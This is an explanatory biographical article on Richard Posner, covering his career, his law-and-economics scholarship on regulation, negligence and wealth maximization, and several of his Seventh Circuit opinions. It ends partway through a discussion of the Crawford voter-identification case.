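# Richard Posner: scholar of law and economics, federal appeals judge and author of Catastrophe

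## Who was Richard Posner, and what led to the University of Chicago?

Richard Allen Posner (11 January 1939 – 10 November 2026) was an American legal scholar and federal judge. He joined the University of Chicago Law School in 1969 and sat on the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit from 1981 to 2017. He helped found law and economics, which uses economic theory to explain what legal rules do and to judge whether they are good. His textbook *Economic Analysis of Law* (1973) became the field's standard work. His later book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) dealt with dangers that could end civilization. In its death notice, the University of Chicago Law School (2026) said he wrote about 3,300 judicial opinions, hundreds of articles and dozens of books.

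Posner's academic and judicial careers overlapped for 36 years. He kept teaching part-time at Chicago after President Ronald Reagan appointed him to the bench, and he wrote most of his books as a sitting judge. Andrew Rosenfield, who founded a consulting firm with Posner in 1977, recalled in the University of Chicago Law School's *The Many Sides of Richard Posner* (2026) that Posner "never saw any tension" between the two jobs. Thanawala noted in *Richard Posner, prolific legal scholar and outspoken appeals court judge, dies* (2026) that one of Posner's sons, Eric Posner, is also a law professor at Chicago.

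The US federal courts have three levels. District courts hold trials. A party that loses there can go to a federal appeals court, where a panel, usually of three judges, reviews the case for legal error without hearing new witnesses. The Supreme Court is above the appeals courts but accepts only a small fraction of the cases brought to it. The Seventh Circuit is the appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and its decision is final for most people who litigate there.

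The common law is law that judges make by deciding cases, as opposed to statutes. A judge settles a dispute and gives reasons, later judges follow the decision as a precedent, and over many years the precedents add up to rules. Much American law on accidents, contracts and property grew this way, without any legislature designing it.

Cost-benefit analysis compares the cost of a measure with the value of the harm it should prevent or the good it should do. Suppose a guard rail costs $10,000 and removes a one-in-a-hundred chance of an accident that would do $2 million of damage. The expected harm is $20,000, so the rail is worth building. Posner applied this kind of reasoning to almost everything he wrote about, though nothing in his schooling suggested that he would.

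### Yale and Harvard

Posner studied English at Yale College and graduated summa cum laude in 1959. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Richard Posner* records that he was a Scholar of the House, a Yale distinction for seniors who spend the year on one large project. His project was a 321-page study of W. B. Yeats's late poems. Cleanth Brooks, a leader of the New Criticism, supervised it. Critics in this school read a poem as a self-contained object and set aside the author's life and politics.

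Some of that seems to have stuck. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who taught law and literature with Posner at Chicago decades later, told the University of Chicago Law School that he disapproved of her interest in the social and political themes of novels and plays, and would announce to the class that what she had just said was nonsense. (She added that the harshness was play-acting and that the students loved it.)

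Posner then went to Harvard Law School, where he graduated first in the class of 1962 and was president of the *Harvard Law Review*, the top post on the student-edited journal, according to Princeton University's *Brief Biographical Sketch* (2007). The Federal Judicial Center's *Posner, Richard Allen*, the official record of his career, lists only his undergraduate and law degrees. He had no degree in economics, although he did more than almost anyone to bring the subject into American law.

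### Government work, 1962–1968

A Harvard graduate with that record usually went on to a Supreme Court clerkship, a year spent helping a justice with research and drafting. Posner clerked in 1962–63 for Justice William Brennan, the leading liberal on the Court. A profile in the Texas Observer (1984) repeated a story from the magazine *American Lawyer* that Brennan once said at a party that he had met only two authentic geniuses, Posner and Justice William O. Douglas. The story is third-hand, but it fits Posner's reputation.

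Posner then held three more government posts, for which the University of Chicago Law School's *Richard A. Posner* and the Federal Judicial Center give the same dates. From 1963 to 1965 he was assistant to Philip Elman, a liberal member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC polices deceptive advertising and shares with the Justice Department the enforcement of antitrust law, the law against monopolies and agreements that restrain competition. From 1965 to 1967 Posner worked in the office of the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Supreme Court. The Solicitor General then was Thurgood Marshall, who soon became the first Black justice.

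In the autumn of 1967 Posner became general counsel to President Lyndon Johnson's Task Force on Communications Policy. He later called the title rather grandiose, since the staff was only five or six people and just one of the others was a lawyer. The post mattered because it put him to work on the telephone industry, which AT&T then dominated. He remained involved with AT&T for years. In *The Decline and Fall of AT&T*, Posner (2008) recalled that he consulted for the company when the Justice Department sued to break it up, and that he advised its chairman against going into computers.

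By 1968, Posner had worked for Brennan, Elman, Marshall and a Johnson task force, and people who knew him generally considered him a liberal. He had also seen from the inside how the government polices competition and regulates a monopoly. Two articles he published in 1969 show what he concluded from this experience.

### Two articles on regulation

The earlier paper, *Natural Monopoly and Its Regulation* (Posner, 1969), appeared in the *Stanford Law Review* in February of that year. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. If C(q) is the cost of producing an amount q, this means that C(q₁ + q₂) is less than C(q₁) + C(q₂), however the firms divide the output.

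Some invented numbers show why. A telephone network costs $10 million a year to maintain, whatever the traffic, and each call adds one cent. A single company carrying a billion calls a year spends $20 million, or two cents a call. Two companies that split the traffic must maintain two networks, so together they spend $30 million, or three cents a call. Competition here wastes $10 million a year, but without it the single company has no rival to keep its price near two cents.

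In *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, Joskow (2007) lists the problems textbooks expect from a natural monopoly, including excessive prices, inefficient production and poor service. Joskow also points out that merely having monopoly power is not illegal under US antitrust law. A firm that gained its monopoly naturally has broken no rule, so the standard remedy was a public commission with power over prices and entry by new firms.

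Posner argued that natural monopoly does not justify regulation. The Cato Institute's *Posner on monopolies* (1999) lists his reasons: people exaggerate the evils of natural monopoly, it is highly questionable whether regulation controls them, and regulation costs a great deal.

The telephone example helps explain the claim about exaggeration, which is the least intuitive. If the company charges four cents instead of two, and the number of calls falls from a billion to 800 million, callers are $18 million worse off, assuming demand falls in a straight line between those points. The company is $14 million better off, which offsets that much of the callers' loss. Society's net loss is $4 million, which comes from the calls that people no longer make. If hearings, lawyers, accountants and the regulator's mistakes cost more than $4 million a year, then on this accounting the public would do better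 to leave the monopoly alone.

There are also simple reasons to doubt that regulation works. A commission that sets prices to cover a firm's costs plus a fair return takes away much of the firm's reason to keep its costs down. It also has to rely on the firm for most of its information about those costs. And a commission that controls entry to the market can end up protecting the monopolist from newcomers whose technology would have made the market competitive.

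How far one agrees with Posner depends a good deal on how one treats that $14 million. Anyone who objects to callers paying shareholders will not agree that it should be left out of the calculation, and Joskow's list of the usual complaints includes undesirable effects on distribution. The argument also assumes some limit to what a monopolist can charge. Telephone callers could write letters instead, but households have no such alternative to piped water, so an unregulated water company is more worrying.

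Posner concluded more broadly, in a passage that the Cato Institute quotes, that government should concentrate on problems that it knows to be substantial, that government action has caused and that the private sector cannot solve. He found it "doubtful that natural monopoly is among them." The article started a debate, and Posner published a reply in the same journal. In the following decades the United States deregulated airlines, trucking and long-distance telephone service, which he discussed in a preface to the 1999 reprint. That record supports him only in part, because airlines and trucking were never convincing natural monopolies, and the local water and electricity networks that are natural monopolies mostly remain regulated. Lawyers still use the article. McNish (2026) cited it in the first footnote of a piece on the current debate over whether antitrust doctrine needs reform.

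The other article, "The Federal Trade Commission", appeared in the *University of Chicago Law Review* and examined Posner's former employer. He reviewed the 260 restraint-of-trade cases that the commission had brought in fiscal 1963, roughly the year before he arrived, and considered whether each had been worth bringing. According to a 1981 article in the archive of the Cato Institute, he concluded that 99.5 percent of them, or all but about one, were "misguided".

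The number should be treated with caution because it covers a single year and Posner did the grading himself, by his own economic standard. But others shared his general complaint. The American Bar Association, the main professional body of US lawyers, had set up a commission to study the FTC. *Report of the ABA Commission to Study the Federal Trade Commission* (1969) lists Posner among the commission's members. The group as a whole told the FTC that it was misallocating its resources on trivial cases and on price discrimination cases that did more harm than good. At about the same time, Elman, still an FTC commissioner, was raising serious questions about the agency's structure.

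Price discrimination is an example of what these critics had in mind. The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 limits suppliers' freedom to charge competing shops different prices, and was meant to protect small shops from chains. But a supplier who wants to give a chain a discount risks a lawsuit, so the safe course is to give nobody a discount. An agency whose job is to protect competition can thus keep prices up. Posner returned to the subject in a short 1976 book on the Act, and he later argued that the government should abolish the FTC.

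### Director, Stigler and the move to Chicago

Posner left Washington in 1968 to become an associate professor at Stanford Law School, where he stayed one year. During that year he met Aaron Director, who introduced him to the economic approach to legal rules (Medema, 2010, *Richard A. Posner*).

Director was an economist who had spent most of his career at the University of Chicago Law School. He published very little. According to the Hoover Institution, his friend George Stigler, a Chicago economist and later a Nobel laureate, used to say that most of Director's articles had come out under his colleagues' names. His influence came through teaching. For years he taught antitrust with Edward Levi, who later became dean of the law school, president of the university and US Attorney General. In 1958 Director founded the *Journal of Law and Economics*. Posner was among the colleagues who later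 taught the antitrust course with him, according to the University of Chicago Chronicle.

The method was to take a business practice that the courts condemned as monopolistic and ask whether it would be profitable. The classic case is predatory pricing, where a big firm sells below cost to drive out a small one. If the big firm sells 90 units and the rival 10, and both lose a dollar on each, the big firm loses $90 while the rival loses $10. The big firm then has to recover its losses by charging high prices, which will attract new rivals. Buying the small firm would often be cheaper. So a judge who sees a large company cut its prices should at least consider that it may just be competing. Economists later found situations in which predation does make sense, such as when it scares off a series of possible entrants, and the Chicago view is no longer the only respectable one. But in 1968 the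 method was a new way of questioning legal doctrine for most lawyers.

Stigler, whom Posner also met while at Stanford, had asked the same sort of question about regulators. In the early 1960s he compared electricity prices in states with and without rate regulation and found hardly any difference. That finding would have mattered to Posner, who had just served on a presidential task force on telephones.

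Director and Stigler only partly explain the change in Posner's thinking. The natural monopoly article was in print within months of his arrival at Stanford, so he must have brought at least some of its scepticism with him from Washington. His politics were also changing, partly in reaction to what he saw as the excesses of the late 1960s. Most likely, government work had given him examples of regulation going wrong, and the two economists gave him a general theory to explain them, which he could also apply to areas of law that had never had a regulator.

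The University of Chicago Law School already led the field of law and economics, which, according to the school, is what drew Posner there in 1969 as a full professor at the age of 30. He began with antitrust and public utility regulation, which he knew from Washington, and soon moved on to accidents, contracts and court procedure. Frank Easterbrook, then a student at the school and later a fellow judge on the Seventh Circuit, took Posner's seminar while also studying with Ronald Coase, another founder of the field. Easterbrook told the law school that Coase thought of economics as a way to analyze markets, whereas Posner was "an economic imperialist" who believed it could be used to analyze everything, including family life.

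## What did Posner add to the economic analysis of law?

### Coase and Calabresi

Posner did not invent the economic analysis of law. He credited two men who began publishing on it at the start of the 1960s: Ronald Coase, a British economist who later joined the Chicago law faculty, and Guido Calabresi, a young professor at Yale Law School. Posner wrote in *The Costs of Accidents: A Reassessment* that before their articles, the only economic question anyone saw in accident law was how best to compensate the victims.

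Coase's article "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960) dealt with the harm that one business does to another. Suppose sparks from a railway burn $500 worth of a farmer's crops each year, and a device to stop the sparks costs $300 a year. If the farmer can claim damages, the railway will buy the device because it costs less than the damages. If the farmer has no claim, he can offer the railway $400 a year to buy it, and both gain. The crops survive either way, and the law only determines who pays. But Coase also stressed that bargaining takes time and money. If the crops belong to 200 farmers who would have to organize and split the bill, they may never make the offer, and the crops will then burn unless the law makes the railway pay for the damage.

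Accidents between strangers are the extreme case, since a driver cannot negotiate in advance with every pedestrian he might hit. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Calabresi argued that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way is to put the loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Calabresi thought the existing law did this poorly and wanted to reform it.

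### *Economic Analysis of Law*

Posner applied this way of thinking to nearly everything that law schools taught. The tradition he challenged, as Minda describes it in *The Lawyer-Economist at Chicago*, was that of Christopher Columbus Langdell, who taught students at Harvard in the 1870s to treat law as a science whose principles they could discover by reading a fairly small number of appellate decisions. Posner also worked through legal doctrines in *Economic Analysis of Law* (1973), but he asked what each one gave people an incentive to do.

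His treatment of contracts is a good example. Suppose a manufacturer agrees to sell a machine for $10,000 to a buyer who would get $12,000 of value from it, and a second buyer then offers $15,000. The manufacturer can break the contract, pay the first buyer $2,000 for the lost gain, and still end up $3,000 better off. The first buyer is no worse off, and the machine goes to the person who values it most. Posner concluded that courts were right to make contract breakers pay compensation and generally right not to punish them. One objection is that the first buyer could have taken the machine and resold it for $15,000, so the rule mostly determines whether the manufacturer or the first buyer gets the gain. Many people also think promises should be kept even when breaking them would leave no one worse off.

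Coase kept to markets, while Posner, as Easterbrook said, extended economic analysis as far as family life. A wife who works to put her husband through medical school has invested in his future earnings, and she loses the return if they divorce soon after he qualifies. Posner saw alimony partly as a way to repay her. In 1978 he and William Landes, an economist on the Chicago law faculty, analyzed adoption. The law forbade paying a mother for a baby, which held the official price near zero and, as price ceilings usually do, led to long queues and an expensive black market. They suggested an experiment in which adoption agencies could pay some pregnant women to give birth and give up the child. Critics called this baby selling, and Posner had to respond to the criticism for decades.

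Richard Epstein, a Chicago colleague who often disagreed with Posner, told the University of Chicago Law School that the textbook immediately left the faculty "agog" and that Posner seemed to write a chapter a week. Somin (2026), in *Judge Richard Posner, RIP*, still calls it the best overview of the field. Arthur Leff of Yale was more critical in a 1974 review, comparing the first edition to a picaresque novel whose hero, economic analysis, rides from one field of law to the next. Leff also objected that what people are willing to pay depends on how much money they have, a point that later gave Posner a good deal of trouble.

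In *On Richard Posner*, the law professor Cass Sunstein (2026) thinks Posner's lasting change was to get lawyers to ask what effects a rule has. Before Posner, Sunstein says, they often ignored consequences and asked which values a rule embodied or whether it fit their intuitions. This is a little unfair to the legal realists of the 1920s and 1930s, who also wanted to know how law worked in practice. But Posner had a general theory for predicting how people would respond to a rule, which the realists lacked.

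### Negligence and the Hand formula

In "A Theory of Negligence" (1972), Posner argued that judges had been minimizing the cost of accidents all along. This was a more surprising position than that of Calabresi, who wanted them to start doing so. The paper appeared in the first issue of the *Journal of Legal Studies*, of which Posner was the founding editor. The tort scholar Gary Schwartz notes that the journal became a sympathetic forum for large numbers of articles on the economics of accident law.

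Posner took his definition of negligence from Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York. In 1947 Hand had to decide whether a barge owner was partly to blame for an accident that happened while the barge's attendant was ashore. He wrote that the answer depended on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of the accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). A party is negligent if B is less than P times L.

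If an accident has a 1 percent chance of causing a $50,000 loss, the expected loss is $500. A firm that omits a $300 precaution against it is negligent, because it has exposed other people to a $500 expected loss to save itself $300. A firm that omits a $700 precaution is not negligent, even if the accident happens and someone loses $50,000.

Most precautions come in degrees, so the test works only if a court applies it to each extra step. Say a $300 fence cuts the chance of the accident from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. The expected loss falls from $500 to $100, so the fence saves $400 and is worth building. Spending another $200 on a higher fence would cut the chance to 0.1 percent and save only $50 more. A victim who complains that there was no fence should therefore win, but one who insists on the high fence should lose, because it costs $500 in all and saves $450.

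Strict liability, which makes a firm pay for harm whether or not it took reasonable care, would produce the same precautions as negligence. A firm that has to pay for every accident will still spend $300 to avoid a $500 expected loss, but not $700. Under strict liability, however, the firm rather than the victim bears the loss from accidents that were not worth preventing. Posner generally preferred negligence. It gives potential victims a reason to be careful, and it keeps many claims out of court. The advantage of strict liability is that it gives a railway a reason to run fewer trains through dangerous places, whereas courts applying the Hand formula seldom ask how many trains a railway should run.

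Posner read 1,528 American appellate decisions in accident cases from 1875 to 1905 to find out what judges had done. He concluded that the main function of the negligence system was to bring about roughly the efficient level of accidents and safety. Many historians believed instead that courts of that period had adopted negligence to protect young industries from the cost of the injuries they caused. Posner applied his explanation even to the fellow-servant rule, under which a worker hurt by a careless colleague could not sue their employer unless the employer knew that the colleague was habitually careless. He argued that this exception gave workers a strong reason to report dangerous colleagues.

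That is ingenious, but a determined economist can find an efficiency rationale for almost any rule, and as with the FTC cases, Posner judged the results himself. The opinions he read seldom gave figures for B, P or L, so another reader could not easily check whether the results matched the formula. Wright goes further in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*. He says that courts rarely mention the test and that it almost never explains their decisions, which rest on ideas of justice and on the rights and relationships of the parties. By Wright's count, Hand mentioned the test in only eleven opinions in five decades as a federal judge and applied it in none.

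A defender can answer that judges may follow the logic without writing out the algebra, much as people catch balls without knowing physics. Hylton (2024) argues that the economic theory has successfully explained the grounds of accident law, and that the drafters of the Restatement, an influential summary of the common law, have made too little use of it. Schwartz reviewed the evidence on whether the law changes behavior and found that liability deters some careless conduct, though less exactly than the economists' models imply.

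### Does the common law tend toward efficiency?

Posner extended the claim from accidents to the common law as a whole. He argued that judge-made rules on property, contracts and accidents look as if someone had designed them to make society as rich as possible. Rubin, an economist who surveyed the literature, traces the claim mainly to Posner. But Posner had not shown why judges, most of whom knew no economics, would arrive at such rules.

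Rubin and others proposed an answer that does not depend on the judges. In the railway example, a bad rule would excuse the railway from buying the $300 device. Farmers would keep losing $500 a year in burned crops, and some would go to court to challenge the rule. Under a good rule, the railway would buy the device, and with fewer fires, fewer people would have reason to sue. Litigants therefore challenge bad rules more often than good ones, and even judges who decided at random would overturn more of the bad ones.

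In *Adjudication as a Private Good* (1978), Landes and Posner thought that this literature overstated the common law's tendency to produce efficient rules, even though Posner had started the argument. The other critics Rubin lists include Mario Rizzo, who argued that judges would need far too much information to find the efficient rule, and Gillian Hadfield, who pointed out that judges see a biased sample of disputes. People who have adapted to a rule never come to court, so the judge does not learn how it has burdened them.

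The claim holds up best as a rough description of accident law. It remains unproven as a general rule about legal history, and the mechanism is its weakest part.

### Wealth maximization and Ronald Dworkin

In the late 1970s Posner also argued that judges should aim for efficiency, by which he meant the largest total value, measured by what people are willing to pay. He called this goal wealth maximization. He preferred it to utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize happiness, partly because courts can observe prices but not happiness.

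Later editions of Posner's own textbook illustrate the difficulty with a very scarce drug that makes children grow. A poor family has a child who will be a dwarf without it, and a rich family has a child of normal height who would gain a few inches. The rich family will pay more, so by Posner's measure the drug is worth more to them. He was defining value, and he knew that most readers would find the result unattractive.

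Ronald Dworkin, the leading legal philosopher of the time, attacked the idea in "Is Wealth a Value?" (1980). In one of his examples, Derek would sell a book he owns for $2, and Amartya would pay $3 for it. A tyrant takes the book from Derek without compensation and gives it to Amartya. Society is now a dollar richer by Posner's measure. Dworkin then added that Derek, who is poor and sick, loves the book and would sell it only because he needs medicine, while Amartya is rich and might never read it. Dworkin denied that the transfer had made society better in any respect, even one outweighed by its unfairness.

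This step favors Dworkin. If wealth were valuable in itself, the extra dollar should have some value, but it is hard to say what that value is. Posner can reply that no sensible legal system lets officials seize books when the two people could trade, but that argument is about incentives and mistakes and does not show that the dollar is worth having.

The *Journal of Legal Studies* printed Dworkin's attack in its 1980 symposium *Change in the Common Law*, with a second critical article by Anthony Kronman of Yale. Posner explained in *The Value of Wealth* that Kronman was originally going to comment on Dworkin's paper but decided to write a full article instead. That left Posner, "their principal target", to comment on both papers.

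Posner's main reply that year, which he set out most fully in a separate article, relied on consent. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses has no complaint, because he accepted the risk when he bought it. Posner thought many legal rules worked similarly. Suppose all drivers face the same risks, and each would pay $400 a year for insurance under strict liability but $350 under negligence, including cover for his own injuries. Every driver would choose negligence in advance. A driver later injured by a careful motorist could not sue, but his lower premiums would already have compensated him.

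That reply works fairly well for drivers but much less well for anyone else. A pedestrian who owns no car suffers the injury but doesn't benefit from cheaper motor insurance. The drivers never actually agreed to anything either, and Dworkin objected that hypothetical consent is not a form of consent. The reply therefore supports Posner only where the same people gain and lose from a rule over time, and even there consent or fairness justifies the rule, with wealth as a by-product.

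Posner gave up most of the philosophical claim in *The Problems of Jurisprudence* (1990). He accepted that wealth maximization could conflict with strong moral intuitions and that it depended on who initially owned what. He now defended it on practical grounds, arguing that countries that protect property and trade tend to be prosperous, and that judges have poor tools for redistributing income, which legislatures can do through taxes and benefits. This retreat supports Dworkin's answer to the question in his title. It leaves much of Posner's advice to judges intact, since a judge in an ordinary accident case can still use the Hand formula without treating wealth as the ultimate value.

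### Antitrust and Lexecon

Posner's views changed antitrust law more than any other area of law in his lifetime. In *Antitrust Law: An Economic Perspective* (1976), he argued that antitrust law should have a single economic goal, and he applied the price-theory method he had learned from Director. Robert Bork, a Yale professor and later a federal judge, reached similar conclusions in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). Both wanted courts to stop protecting small firms from efficient rivals and to ask whether a practice raised prices or reduced output. Courts and agencies largely adopted that test from the late 1970s on. Posner was less permissive than Bork on some points, and he thought the government could prosecute firms that kept prices high by tacit understanding, even if they had never met in secret.

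He also revised the calculation behind his 1969 article on natural monopoly. In the telephone example, the company's $14 million gain offset most of the callers' $18 million loss. In "The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation" (1975), Posner pointed out that firms will spend money on things like lobbyists and lawyers to win or keep such a profit. If they spend the whole $14 million that way, the full $18 million is waste. This makes private monopoly look much worse than it had in 1969. Posner still argued against regulation, because regulators often create the monopolies that firms compete to obtain. But his assumption that firms spend the whole profit competing for it is extreme, and some of the spending, such as research, benefits the public.

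In 1977, Posner, Rosenfield and Landes founded Lexecon, a consulting firm that supplied economic analysis and expert witnesses for lawsuits, especially in antitrust. Once judges began asking whether a practice raised prices, both sides in a big case needed economists. The firm is now part of Compass Lexecon.

The focus on consumer prices drew heavy criticism in the 2020s. Lina Khan, who became known for a 2017 article on Amazon, chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025. She and her allies argued that a test based on prices misses harm to workers, suppliers and future competitors, and works poorly for online services that charge users nothing. In 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department issued merger guidelines that covered competition for workers. Posner's son Eric supported part of the criticism in *How Antitrust Failed Workers* (2021). Supporters of the older test answer that judges can at least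 measure prices, and that an agency with many goals can justify almost any decision. The argument about workers fits most easily into Richard Posner's framework, since an employer that holds down wages uses market power much as a seller does when it raises prices.

### Behavioral economics

Posner's theory assumes that people respond rationally to incentives, while behavioral economists study the ways they do not. In a well-known set of experiments, researchers gave coffee mugs to a randomly chosen half of a group of students and let the whole group trade. The owners wanted roughly twice as much for a mug as the others would pay. This matters for wealth maximization because, if owning a thing raises its value to the owner, awarding a right may change who values it most. A court therefore cannot always identify that person first and then award the right accordingly.

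In the 1990s Sunstein, Christine Jolls and the economist Richard Thaler presented a paper on behavioral law and economics at a Chicago workshop. Sunstein recalls that Posner criticized them forcefully. Posner thought that the psychologists had found some "quirks" of no great importance, and that the assumption of rationality was fundamentally right, above all for law. But before he fell ill, Sunstein says, Posner wrote him a note saying that he had become much more positive and had revised the latest edition of *Economic Analysis of Law* accordingly. Sunstein has a stake in this account, since it has Posner moving toward his side. If he is right, it was a considerable concession from a man who had spent 40 years on the rational model.

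### Citation counts

Fred Shapiro, a librarian at Yale Law School, spent decades counting how often legal writers cite one another. His 1996 list ranked individual articles, and Landes and Posner complained that it should have ranked authors and included books. They noted that Dworkin did not appear on it. Shapiro agreed but thought the work would be nearly impossible, until two companies gave him a database. Posner came first in the resulting ranking, *The Most-Cited Legal Scholars* (Shapiro 2000).

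Posner ranked first again in Shapiro's *Most-Cited Legal Scholars Revisited* (2021), with 48,852 citations. Sunstein had 35,584, Dworkin 20,778, Calabresi 10,504 and Bork 10,464. Shapiro used a different database the second time, so the rankings are safer to compare across the two studies than the totals.

Shapiro warns against reading too much into such figures. He thinks they measure "impact", meaning that other scholars found the work useful or provocative enough to cite, not whether it was good or correct. A scholar who cites Posner to dispute his views on baby selling adds as much to the count as one who cites him to adopt the Hand formula. Each coauthor gets full credit, which helped Posner because he often wrote with Landes. The count favors scholars with long careers or in fields with a large literature. It covers only citations in law reviews, so it misses economists who cited Posner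 in their own journals. It also leaves out citations to his judicial opinions.

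## How did Posner decide cases, and why did the judge retire in 2017?

### Appointment and opinions

Shapiro's rankings leave out Posner's judicial opinions, which had legal force. President Reagan nominated him to the Seventh Circuit on 27 October 1981, and the Senate confirmed him four weeks later, according to the Federal Judicial Center. He was 42. From 1993 to 2000 he was chief judge, a post that is assigned by seniority and involves running the court on top of a judge's ordinary caseload.

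Posner wrote some 3,300 opinions in 36 years, or about 90 a year. He wrote them himself, while most federal judges edit drafts by their law clerks. The University of Chicago Law School noted that he disdained jargon. In *The Young Astronomers*, Baird (2007) compared his clear, effortless prose with Oliver Wendell Holmes's and called the two men the dominant judge-scholars in the American legal tradition. Posner also had no patience with legal formality. He described the *Bluebook*, the standard guide to legal citation, as "a monstrous growth", and gave his clerks a manual about 1 percent as long. In a 2011 opinion, he rebuked lawyers for ignoring an unfavorable precedent and included photographs of an ostrich with its head in the sand and a man in a suit doing the same.

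### Legal pragmatism

Posner called his approach to judging pragmatic. He told the *New York Times* in 2017 that he paid very little attention to legal rules, statutes and constitutional provisions. He said a case was just a dispute, and a judge should first "forget about the law" and ask what a sensible resolution would be. The judge would then check whether a recent Supreme Court precedent or some other legal obstacle stood in the way. He said one rarely did, and that such precedents were "often extremely easy to get around."

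The obvious objection is that this lets judges put their own preferences above the law. Federal judges are unelected and serve for life. Two judges may also disagree about what is sensible, in which case the outcome depends on which of them hears the appeal. Dworkin argued in *Law's Empire* (1986) that pragmatism leaves people with no real legal rights, because a pragmatist honors past legal decisions only when that seems useful and can therefore disregard a right whenever it becomes inconvenient.

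Posner gave his fullest reply in *How Judges Think* (2008). He wrote that most cases are routine and the rules settle them. In the rest, the text and precedents don't determine the outcome, so every judge has to rely on something else, including judges who say they only apply the text. In Posner's view, pragmatists at least admit this. He also insisted that a sensible judge considers the effects of a ruling beyond the two parties. People rely on contracts and statutes when they make plans, so a pragmatist has to weigh the harm of ignoring clear law.

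I would not say the reply disposes of the objection, but it is a good one for hard cases.

Posner went further in the 2017 interview by describing precedents as easy to get around, which means he did not treat them as much of a constraint. Even a judge who counts predictability among the consequences of a ruling still decides how much weight to give it.

### A chemical spill: *Indiana Harbor*

Pragmatism is least controversial where the law has no settled answer, as in Posner's best-known accident case, *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co* (Posner, 1990). In January 1979 the chemical manufacturer American Cyanamid loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile into a leased railroad tank car in Louisiana, bound for its plant in New Jersey. Acrylonitrile is flammable, highly toxic and possibly carcinogenic. At a switching yard just south of Chicago, workers saw it gushing from an outlet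 with a broken lid and took two hours to stop it. The authorities evacuated about 3,000 people for a few hours. Roughly a quarter of the load escaped. The state ordered the small railroad that ran the yard to clean up, which cost the railroad $981,022.75.

The railroad sued Cyanamid for the money. It argued that shipping such a chemical through a big city was abnormally dangerous, so Cyanamid should be strictly liable. Moran (1987), the trial judge, agreed, but Posner reversed the decision.

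Posner started from an 1822 case about a balloonist who came down in a New York vegetable garden, where a crowd rushing to help him trampled the crop. The balloonist had not been careless, since nobody could then steer a balloon to an exact spot. Negligence law therefore could not prevent such accidents, but strict liability could, because a balloonist who has to pay for every bad landing has a reason to fly elsewhere or less often.

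Posner thought the tank car was different. Acrylonitrile does not eat through a tank, and a well-maintained car rarely leaks, so somebody's carelessness had caused the spill. The threat of a negligence suit should be enough to make people maintain their tank cars.

Posner doubted that strict liability would move the chemical away from Chicago, because the main American rail lines meet in cities, and a detour often means a longer trip on worse track. If a detour added a third to the distance, on track where leaks were twice as likely per mile, leaks would be about 2.7 times as frequent, and the detour would reduce the expected damage only if the average leak did less than three-eighths as much harm. Posner also thought it unrealistic to expect a chemical company to study railroading to pick the safest route. He suggested that the houses might be in the wrong place, and compared them to a home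 between the runways at O'Hare airport. He sent the case back so that the railroad could try to prove negligence.

Law schools still teach the opinion, though it continues to draw criticism. *Why Indiana Harbor Is the Worst Torts Decision in American History* (2023) argues that it made courts reluctant to impose strict liability even on businesses that expose others to high risks. Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, thought the outcome sensible but would have reached it more simply, on the ground that the railroad's business included moving dangerous chemicals under contract and it had arguably accepted the risk.

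Sykes's ground seems better, because it would not apply to the evacuated neighbors, who had no contract with anyone. Under Posner's reasoning, they too would have to prove negligence. That could be hard, because the car's owner, Cyanamid and two railroads had all had a chance to damage the lid. Posner considered the problem of proof and distinguished an earlier case in which a gasoline tanker had exploded and destroyed the evidence. But the broken lid, though it survived, would not necessarily show who had broken it.

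One argument for Posner's general preference for negligence over strict liability is that if one driver must pay for every collision, the other loses some of the incentive to stay off the road. Levmore (2019) makes this point in *Richard Posner, the Decline of the Common Law, and the Negligence Principle*. In Levmore's view, Posner influenced the choice between the two rules more than any other judge in 75 years. Wright argues that the Hand formula rarely explains even Posner's own decisions, so it may have mattered less to his judging than one would expect.

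### Following a bad precedent: *Khan*

In *Barkat U. Khan and Khan & Associates, Inc. v. State Oil Company* (Posner, 1996), a Supreme Court precedent directly constrained Posner's decision. Barkat Khan ran a gas station leased from State Oil, which suggested a retail price and sold him gasoline for 3.25 cents a gallon less. If he charged more than the suggested price, he had to pay State Oil the difference. With a suggested price of $1.20, for example, charging $1.25 would mean paying State Oil the extra five cents, so he would lose customers and gain nothing.

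State Oil had in effect set a maximum price. In *Albrecht v. Herald Co.* (1968), the Supreme Court had held that a supplier that caps a dealer's prices breaks antitrust law, whatever the effect on competition. Posner thought this rule was bad economics because it protected dealers at the expense of their customers. A supplier sells more when its dealers keep their prices down, so it has good reason to stop a dealer with a local monopoly from overcharging.

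State Oil gave Posner two reasons not to apply *Albrecht*. The first was that *Albrecht* had involved a second distributor. Posner answered that the Supreme Court had given that fact no weight, and that it was "not cricket" to rely on it, since no two cases are exactly alike and any precedent could be evaded in this way. State Oil also argued that later decisions had implicitly overruled *Albrecht*. Posner wrote of its "increasingly wobbly, moth-eaten foundations" and thought the Supreme Court probably would overrule it, and should, but he held that only the Supreme Court could do so. Khan's antitrust claim was therefore allowed to proceed.

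The Supreme Court unanimously overruled *Albrecht* the next year in *State Oil Co. v. Khan*. O'Connor (1997) quoted Posner's economic analysis and his insult to *Albrecht*, but said his court had been right to follow the precedent.

This respect for precedent is hard to reconcile with Posner's remark in 2017 that precedents were easy to get around. A pragmatist can explain it, since businesses could not plan if every appeals court discarded the precedents it disliked, and attacking *Albrecht* openly invited the Supreme Court to act. But a pragmatist could also have found reasons to accept State Oil's arguments. The case is therefore good evidence that Posner respected precedent in 1996, but weaker evidence that his theory required it.

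### Voter identification: *Crawford*

In 2007 Posner wrote the 2–1 decision upholding an Indiana law that required in-person voters to show photo identification. Opponents said the law would keep poor and elderly citizens from voting. Posner accepted, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Indiana Voting Law Upheld* noted, that it would deter some people from voting, and he assumed it would hurt one party more than the other. But he thought the right to vote was at stake on both sides, because a fraudulent vote cancels out an honest one. Opponents pointed out that Indiana had not prosecuted anyone for impersonating a voter. Posner replied that impersonators are almost impossible to catch without an identification requirement.

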